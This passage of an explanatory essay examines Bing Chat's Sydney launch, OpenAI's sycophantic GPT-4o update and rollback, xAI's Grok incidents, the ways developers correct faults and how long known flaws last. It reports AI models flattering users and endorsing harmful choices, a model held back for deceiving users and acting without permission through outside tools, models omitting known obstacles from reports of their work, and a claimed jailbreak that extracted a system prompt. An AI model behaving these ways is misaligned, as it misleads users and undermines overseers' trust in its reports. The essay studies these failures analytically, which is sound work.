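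The GPT-4 trial went ahead without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up jointly to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board's process as a comprehensive review that had been in place since 2021 and was applied to GPT-4. But Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, 2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it.

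Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned that the companies needed reliable habits before the technology became more powerful. The board might not have caught Sydney's hostility even if it had done a review before the trial, but the review would have given its members a reason to ask what users in India were reporting.

### OpenAI's warning

The forum thread may not have been Microsoft's only warning. In 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had told Microsoft early that year that the model needed more training and had urged it to slow down the integration into Bing, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. This evidence is weaker than the forum post, which anyone could read, because the *Journal* relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and OpenAI had an interest in appearing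 the more careful partner.

The report fits a guess Willison made during the first week, that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers and their preferences steer further training. OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, which had been public since November without producing anything like Bing's range of strange replies. The system prompt that von Hagen extracted included instructions to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and not to disclose the name Sydney, but the chatbot disclosed it to several people.

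If the *Journal* was right, Microsoft launched Bing Chat despite a warning from OpenAI, a partner it had strong reason to listen to. That would be a different failure from the one on the forum, where Gupta's specific complaint apparently reached nobody with authority over the launch. OpenAI's warning reached Microsoft but described the problem in general terms. Together, the two warnings would have justified a few days of long, argumentative test conversations before the preview opened.

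### What the cap repaired

Microsoft imposed the cap 10 days after the launch, 5 days after the *Avatar* conversation, and 86 days after Gupta's post. It therefore responded quickly to the February publicity but not to the first known report.

The five-turn cap was a sensible emergency measure. Microsoft could apply it to every user at once, and it was well below the 15 questions at which the company had found problems. The limited preview had also kept the chatbot from most of Bing's users while Microsoft learned. The harm seems to have been mostly distress and embarrassment, which a company can more easily justify risking than physical injury.

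But the cap only shortened conversations and did not change how the model behaved in long ones. It also did little to prevent replies like the one von Hagen received, which did not require a long exchange. Microsoft added a blunter restriction for some subjects. Mollman reported that the chatbot now declined to continue the conversation when asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Going back to an earlier version was not an obvious alternative, since the older Sydney had drawn similar complaints.

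The five-turn limit inconvenienced users with harmless purposes. When they reached it, Microsoft prompted them to start a new topic and cleared the conversation's context, so anyone working through a complicated question had to begin again. According to the company's data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. But in its first-week post, Microsoft had also praised the use of chat for general discovery and "social entertainment", the uses a short limit restricts most.

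Microsoft then loosened the caps, raising the daily limit to 100 turns on 24 February (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023) and allowing 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited steady engineering progress for the March increase (Digital Trends, 2023). The model may well have improved by then, but a month after the launch sessions still had to end before the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so ordinary use could not show whether the original fault was gone. In April Microsoft still listed the turn limit as its remedy for conversational drift and wrote that it was evaluating others.

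## Why did OpenAI's tests and users' ratings both approve the flattering GPT-4o?

Two years after Bing Chat's launch, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o. Unlike Gupta's complaint about Sydney, their doubts reached the people deciding on the launch. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a trial had liked it, then withdrew it within days.

The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The news site Infobae (2026) reported that one Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

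Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May 2025. Willison, who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed this one and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The postmortem is candid about a mistake, but it is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

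### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each involved new training in two stages. The model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote answers to a prompt, OpenAI scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely.

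The scores combined several reward signals, each measuring one quality that the developer wants, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec or popular with users. The model's eventual behaviour therefore depends on how much weight each signal carries.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. The votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what that signal measured.

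A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight u and the primary signal has the remaining weight, 1 − u, the totals are:

- honest answer: 0.8(1 − u) + 0.6u = 0.8 − 0.2u
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − u) + 0.9u = 0.6 + 0.3u

The two are equal when u is 0.4. Training favours honesty when u is below that weight and flattery when it is above. Suppose that two separate changes each add 0.25 to u, which starts at zero. An engineer who tests either change alone will see the honest answer win 0.75 to 0.675. With both changes, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.70.

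The example matches OpenAI's procedure, in which engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. Real training is far more complicated, though, and OpenAI has not published its weights. The April update combined better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

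It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of user votes was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement had described such votes as an ordinary part of how it teaches models to apply the Model Spec. Perhaps only the separate reward signal for votes, or the amount of influence it had, was new.

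### Why each check let the update through

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model before launch, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could have foreseen the need for such a test, because its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner or views, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

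OpenAI had therefore foreseen this failure but not tested for it, whereas the argument for release depends on failures that can't be foreseen.

The safety evaluations were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because they focused on malicious users. A sycophantic model can harm a person who has no bad intentions and asks only for an opinion.

In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, which gave OpenAI a reason to launch. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up votes, and the test also relied partly on thumbs-up votes. If users tended to upvote flattering answers during training, they would do the same in the test.

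A larger trial would not have solved this problem, because adding users reduces random error but does not correct a systematic preference for agreeable answers. A trial with a million users would have favoured the flattering model with greater statistical confidence than a trial with a thousand. Public use is good at exposing rare failures because so many people take part, but that scale does not help when the failure is common and the people who encounter it enjoy it.

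The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned that its tone and style had changed. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and happy users because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

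Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. The decision had some justification, though. The testers' remarks were vague, and if experienced testers feel uneasy about most updates, a company that always waits for them to be satisfied will seldom release anything. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers raise such doubts about models that turn out well.

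OpenAI could have delayed the update for a day or two and asked the testers to find out what felt wrong. Testers who gave the model foolish plans, false beliefs and one-sided accounts of quarrels would probably have noticed the flattery quickly. The good scores didn't justify skipping this work, because none of them measured flattery.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback from users. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday 28 April it began the 24-hour rollback, which its engineers paced to keep the service stable.

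Outside discovery worked impressively well here. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, but people noticed it and circulated screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. OpenAI made its first correction less than three days after the rollout ended. It also had a better remedy than Microsoft had with Bing Chat, because it could return to an earlier version that people had found acceptable.

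OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up but also credited its own monitoring, and it did not distinguish what each contributed. It responded quickly partly because it had people watching the release over a weekend and an older model ready to restore.

The same events can also be read much less favourably, because the testers raised their doubts before the launch, when acting on them would have spared users the faulty model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI has not reported how many of them received sycophantic answers. Some harms of flattery, including the kind that later led to lawsuits, develop too slowly to measure over a weekend.

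Users' votes also helped cause the fault. OpenAI used them to train the model and to approve it, and learned of the mistake from users' complaints. Those complaints were a useful warning, clearer than the testers' and harder to ignore, but OpenAI needed them partly because it had already relied too heavily on the votes.

OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model, but the company decided to launch it based on users' reactions. That decision also seems to treat users' reactions as a substitute for internal testing, at least when testers' doubts are mild. In its postmortem, OpenAI returned to treating real use as a complement to testing. It concluded that evaluations will not catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems, and it promised stricter review before launch.

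### Why users rated the model well and then complained

The people in the trial and the people who complained after the launch were judging different things. A thumbs-up records one person's immediate reaction to one answer, but not the reason for it. When the model is sycophantic, the person rating the answer is also the person it flattered. If ChatGPT calls a user's business plan brilliant, she may be pleased, but the fault is that it calls nearly every business plan brilliant, which she has no way to know.

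When someone publishes a conversation in which GPT-4o praises their business plan, people with no stake in the plan can judge the praise. They can submit a ridiculous plan and compare the answers. They can also explain what is wrong with an answer, whereas a thumbs-down doesn't show whether it was flattering or just too long. In a small trial, affected users have little chance to make such comparisons because they are scattered among everyone else.

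In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it would do less for someone who is happy for months with a chatbot that confirms a false belief, because she would still report being satisfied.

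Complaints also have weaknesses. A screenshot shows that a failure can happen but not how often, and people tend to share the most absurd examples. Votes from a random sample of users can supply a rate, though in this case they measured approval rather than honesty. A developer can combine the strengths of both by turning complaints into test cases and measuring every later model on them. OpenAI now does something similar for factual errors. The hallucination chapters in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), another published safety report, each include a section on cases that users had flagged.

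Complaints can also push a developer towards flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more reserved GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected that it felt "colder". Altman told reporters that the company had already made GPT-5's tone "warmer", according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a CNBC report. OpenAI also restored paying users' access to GPT-4o, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

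These users may have had good reasons, since an answer can be both warm and honest. VICE's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* (2025) expressed a preference for the plainer GPT-5, but gave a first impression that the more casual GPT-5.1, released that November, had avoided sycophancy. Still, the public had asked for less flattery in April and more warmth in August. A developer that follows the loudest complaints will keep changing direction unless it has its own standard for where warmth becomes sycophancy and a way to measure it.

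### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's most important promise was that behavioural problems, such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality flaws, could block a launch. It also said it would act on its testers' impressions even when A/B test results were good.

OpenAI has since held back at least one model because of its behaviour. In September 2026, it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, a summary by the Hong Kong newspaper am730 of a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more deceptive, not always reporting truthfully to users, and more prone to carrying out tasks without their permission, sometimes by calling on outside tools and services. The *Journal* described such a delay by a large developer as rare.

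However, a worse result does not always prevent a launch. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this admission from the company's safety report. OpenAI evidently weighs such problems against a model's other qualities rather than blocking a release over any one of them.

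In both cases OpenAI had test results that revealed the problem. The situation in April 2025 was harder because the scores were good and only the testers' impressions were bad. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has kept its promise for such situations, because the public may never learn that it delayed a launch over a few testers' unease.

OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch and give direct feedback. This could correct some weaknesses of an A/B test, because volunteers know they are assessing something new and can describe what bothers them. They may also be more expert or enthusiastic than ordinary users. OpenAI promised the phase only "in some cases", so it could still launch a model without one.

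The promise to announce even subtle updates is easier to check, because OpenAI publishes *Model Release Notes* that cover changes to the Model Spec as well as new models. An entry from August 2026 describes a revision to the Spec that clarifies how a model should respond to false or unsupported premises. This is directly relevant to sycophancy, since a sycophantic model tends to accept whatever the user assumes.

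### Measurements of sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its release process, and it published results when it launched GPT-5. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for the latest GPT-4o to less than 6% for GPT-5. In a random sample of real answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that GPT-4o's sycophancy could have been reduced further after the rollback, even though the public outcry had ended.

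Two months later, OpenAI extended its testing to emotional reliance, one of the subjects missing from its release process in April. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update of 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve how the model recognises distress and guides people towards support. OpenAI reported that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common.

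This result concerns conversations about mental and emotional distress, so it is related to sycophancy but does not measure it directly. OpenAI used other language models as graders in its tests of disallowed content. This makes large tests practical, but it is unclear how well the graders recognise subtler faults. OpenAI published the results on 27 October, more than three weeks after releasing the updated model.

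OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner in 2026. It wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to feel less "cringe" and GPT-5.5 Instant to be more concise, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August it promised that GPT-5.6 Sol would offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", as quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models*. These are stated intentions, with no measured rate of sycophancy. The table of contents of the GPT-6 Astra system card lists sections on deception and mental health but none named for sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it under another heading.

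On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users that month, and those on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan received Luna, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

OpenAI published an addendum to Luna's system card with the update and lists it on its safety website, *Deployment safety*. As Infobae reported, the addendum shows that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI presented these error rates only in a chart, without exact figures in the text. They were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users had received in August.

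The addendum gives exact scores for OpenAI's health tests, on which the new version also did worse:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

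The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's score. If the old version's standard error was similar and the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, less than half the fall.

This does not prove that reducing flattery caused the errors. OpenAI also shortened the answers by about 12% in the same update, and a shorter answer may omit a qualification or a relevant fact. The HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so brevity alone is a less likely explanation for its decline, but other changes in training could also have contributed.

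It is also hard to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. According to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed observed that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. OpenAI therefore described the update's drawbacks more precisely than its main benefit. The announcement was an improvement on the April 2025 release notes, which gave too little detail about what had changed, but readers still cannot compare Luna's sycophancy before and after the update.

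Many users will notice that ChatGPT praises them less, and some will complain or approve. Few are likely to notice a modest rise in factual errors, because each person sees only a few answers and may not know which are wrong. OpenAI's internal tests detected the rise in errors without user complaints, and the company released the update knowing the results.

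## Does fast correction make up for weak testing?

The third premise of the argument for release is that the developer will correct failures quickly. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good test case for that premise. Microsoft took ten days to restrict Bing Chat, and OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. xAI once silenced Grok 16 hours after a faulty update, yet Grok failed in public at least four times within a year.

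Grok replies to users' posts from its own account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone reading a thread can see a bad reply, whereas a ChatGPT conversation stays private unless the user publishes it. This makes Grok's failures unusually easy for outsiders to find and gives xAI an unusually good chance to correct them quickly.

### The prompt changes of February and May 2025

In February 2025, someone at xAI told Grok to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. xAI reverted the change soon after users began reporting it, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*.

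On 14 May, Grok began to bring up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes two such replies, to questions about a baseball player and a picture of a dog. When users objected that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and returned to the subject.

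xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the change had "circumvented" the existing review process. xAI restored the old prompt but did not disclose who had altered it.

Almost any test would have caught this fault. Reports do not give the share of replies that mentioned South Africa, but even if it was one in ten, a test of 30 ordinary questions would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one such reply. But the person who made the change had avoided review, so a test that staff could skip would not have helped. xAI needed a system that kept any new prompt from going live until it had passed the test.

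Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three safeguards that xAI promised. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Only the compulsory review operates before a change reaches users. The other two safeguards were ways to discover and correct faults faster after release. The monitoring team looks for failures that have already happened, and publishing the prompts, according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online, lets the public give feedback on each change.

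Restoring the prompt stopped the off-topic replies. On 15 May Grok also produced replies questioning whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, which had reportedly included an instruction to doubt "mainstream narratives". By 21 May Grok's answers on both subjects drew on mainstream academic sources. But the underlying weakness, which xAI had left in place after February, was that one employee could change a live product unchecked.

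### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that helped prepare Grok's instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its posts contained Nazi references that no user had asked for.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 PM. If its times are all Pacific, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew something was wrong. The fastest correction in this history could have been faster still, had the company switched Grok off first and looked for the cause afterwards.

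That day Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. The account also said that "thanks to the millions of users on X" the company could quickly find problems and update the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Users did find this problem quickly, but they had also helped cause it by writing the extremist posts that Grok was imitating.

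xAI apologised in the night of 11 to 12 July and gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The update had accidentally restored some deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. Engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they remove parts of a system to see which part causes an effect, and traced the behaviour to three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were "politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they led Grok to echo whatever hatred a thread already contained.

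The investigation is good evidence that internal testing could have found the fault. xAI's engineers isolated the cause by experiment within days, and they could have run similar experiments before the update. They would have needed to show Grok some hateful threads, but xAI had good reason to try that after the Holocaust reply in May and what users did to Microsoft's Tay on the same network in 2016. An engineer could also have found the three old passages without running the model, by simply comparing the full instructions Grok received before and after the update.

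In May, xAI promised to review edits to Grok's prompt. The promised safeguards may have missed the July change because it was made elsewhere in the code, where it altered the instructions Grok received. A check on the final instructions would have covered both kinds of change.

Members of the US Congress wrote to xAI that month to ask what safety tests it completes before updating Grok publicly, whether any of those tests measure the risk of antisemitism, and whether it had followed a different process in May (US Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

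xAI's repair went further than it had in May. The company deleted the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. On its own account this removed the cause of the July posts, and not just the posts. It did not ensure that xAI would test the next change, to a different part of the product, before users had it.

### The sexualised images of winter 2025–26

In late December 2025, people were using Grok to undress others in photographs and sharing the results on X. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied images from a collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Briefly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, which excerpts the same article, reports that a further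 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so those figures are approximate. "Minimal attire" also covers more than abuse, since it could include images of invented people or pictures users had edited of themselves. Even so, the failure was common enough for a tester to find without millions of users, by uploading a photograph of a clothed person and asking Grok to put her in a bikini.

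The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). British law lets Ofcom fine a company that skips this basic check.

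Around 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to all users, but only where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X also limited image tools on the Grok account to paying subscribers. These measures restricted the use of Grok but did not remove its ability to make the images, so a user in a country without such a law could still make one of a woman in a country that has one.

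At least 20 days passed between the first images in Bouchaud's sample and X's announcement, compared with 16 hours in July. The difference probably has more to do with what the company regarded as a failure than with engineering. xAI apologised for the Hitler posts within days, but Musk described British moves against Grok as "any excuse for censorship". Quick correction depends on the developer agreeing that something is wrong, and here it took a regulator's deadline and a formal investigation before X announced its main fix.

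Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures and continued its investigation. By February it had issued no notice of contravention to X or xAI, according to its *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office had opened its own inquiry by then.

A simple calculation shows why fast correction could not make up for xAI's record. If a company has N incidents in a year, each lasting T hours and doing harm at an average rate of h per hour, the year's harm is N × T × h. Fast correction reduces T, and testing mainly reduces N. A developer that halves its response time but has twice as many incidents, because it tests less, causes the same total harm. The formula also overstates the benefit of fast correction, because it assumes that harm stops when the developer acts. Copies of a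 sexualised image, for example, can circulate for years after the tool that made it stops working.

### What each kind of correction can repair

The quickest correction is to switch a model off, which stops every fault at once, including undiagnosed ones. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export controls on them. But people who use a model harmlessly also lose it, so the developer soon comes under pressure to restore it. A partial shutdown, such as X's limits by country and subscription, disrupts fewer users, but anyone who still has access can still trigger the fault.

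Editing the system prompt works well when an instruction caused the fault, as in May, because deleting the instruction removes the cause. It is less reliable when the tendency comes from training, because the new instruction must counteract what the model has learned, and models don't always follow their instructions. New instructions can also have side effects. The July passages about tone and engagement, for example, look harmless unless one considers how they would affect Grok's replies to a neo-Nazi.

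Restoring a prompt may not restore the old behaviour. After xAI withdrew the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained more guarded. Tests in April found that it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might also be adjusting the model itself. If so, the prompts on GitHub show outsiders only one of the ways xAI controls Grok's behaviour.

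An output filter, such as the one xAI introduced on 8 July, is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks the unacceptable ones. It can work while the cause of the problem is still unknown, but it misses some unacceptable answers and blocks some acceptable ones. Suppose a chatbot writes ten million replies a day, of which 1,000 are hateful, and its filter catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking one acceptable reply in a thousand. Each day, 50 hateful replies still get through and about 10,000 harmless ones are blocked. A stricter setting lets fewer hateful replies through but blocks more harmless ones. A filter is also limited to what its makers specified, so one built for hate speech might have allowed a calm, irrelevant paragraph about South African farmers.

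A rollback undoes the update that caused the fault, which a filter does not, but users also lose whatever else the update improved. It helps little when the fault is a feature working as designed, as with image editing, because a rollback would mean removing the feature. Old components also carry risks, as xAI found when instructions it had retired came back into use.

Retraining is the slowest correction and the only one on this list that changes the tendencies the model has learned, but the change may be shallower than it looks. When researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed between March and June, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do given the right prompt) from its behaviour (how it responds to a particular prompt). Pretraining, the first stage of training on text, determines most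 of a model's capability, and later fine-tuning shapes its behaviour. A developer that fine-tunes a model to refuse a dangerous request may leave the ability intact for anyone who finds another way to ask.

Narayanan and Kapoor also showed how a narrow test can mislead. The original researchers had tested whether the models could recognise prime numbers using only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the models did far better on numbers that were not prime, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*. A developer that retests a repaired model only on the prompts users complained about can make a similar mistake and take a change in the model's usual answer for a real improvement.

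A new model version does not automatically lose its predecessor's quirks. *Rare LLM behaviours*, an informal list of oddities, records a harmless example: a tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot impose any of these corrections on the copies. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to switch it off, chooses the system prompt and can remove a filter. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a guide for programmers, presents the permanence of such copies as an advantage, since an open model on one's own server "never gets retired". But it also means that the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous ability after release, so any testing has to be done beforehand.

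### How long known flaws last

The Grok incidents attracted enough attention to force a response. Many other flaws are reported only in research papers, and a November 2026 study measured how long such flaws last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford re-examined 50 widely cited findings about language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. The findings included biases, invented references and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Queen and Zou repeated each test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to the results.

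They then compared the size of each effect in September 2026 with its size in the original paper. A value of 1 means that the effect is as strong as before, and 0 that it has gone. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained:

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
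| Weakened | 17 | social biases, susceptibility to jailbreaks, invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | favouring its own writing, praise that follows the user's preference, poor random numbers |

An effect can still occur after the finding has "expired". In a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied were fake. If the effect is measured by that percentage, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%, although some references would still be fake. Individual models can also still show an effect that has faded overall.

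The expired flaws took about 16 months on average to fade after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic within about six weeks, but a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The average understates how long a typical flaw lasts because it leaves out the 28 findings that have not expired.

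Sixteen months is much longer than xAI's 16 hours. Prompt edits and shutdowns can end an embarrassing episode in a day, but flaws that a model has learned are usually fixed only in new models. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception have expired, yet models now tailor their praise to the user's preferences more than they did when researchers first described this behavior. OpenAI's public embarrassment over GPT-4o did not end this form of flattery across the industry.

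Queen and Zou published their study online without peer review. Turner (2026) welcomed this in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, because months of review would probably have made the results out of date. But the study cannot show that publication caused the repairs. Models may have stopped miscounting letters because they became more capable, and developers may have found some flaws in their own tests. Developers may also have trained models on the published prompts, which would remove a flaw from the test results but not from ordinary use. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would have to compare published flaws with similar ones that stayed private.

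Fixing a flaw in new models doesn't help people who keep using old ones. Business customers switch quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks on Vercel, a service through which companies buy access to many models. But 20% of teams there were still using Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, almost as many as the 22% using Haiku 5.5.

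A fault can become less common in models while its effects accumulate, as with fabricated references. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The audit ended before the newest models appeared. Topaz suspects that the spread of language models, including older ones, caused the rise, though organised fraud may explain part of it.

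The errors that are easiest to notice have also fallen faster than the rest. In a test of research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's errors in which the cited source did not exist from 38.6% to 7%. Errors in which the source existed but did not support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports. A reader can find the first kind with a quick search, but has to read the source to find the second.

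Correcting the model does not correct published papers either. Topaz's team found fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them at the time of the audit.

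## What do jailbreakers and bug bounties contribute?

Many of the people who complained about Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok had come across the faults in ordinary use. Hobbyists, academics, contest entrants and paid bounty hunters search for faults deliberately. They spend thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They recognize a failure when they find one because they were trying to cause it. They are the outsiders best placed to take over the work of a company's own testers, if any outsiders can.

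### Who searches, and why

Hobbyists look for jailbreaks for fun, for reputation, or because they dislike companies restricting what a model will say, and they often publish what they find straight away. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted what he described as its system prompt. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. If such a public claim is true, the developer and people who want to misuse the model learn of the flaw at the same time.

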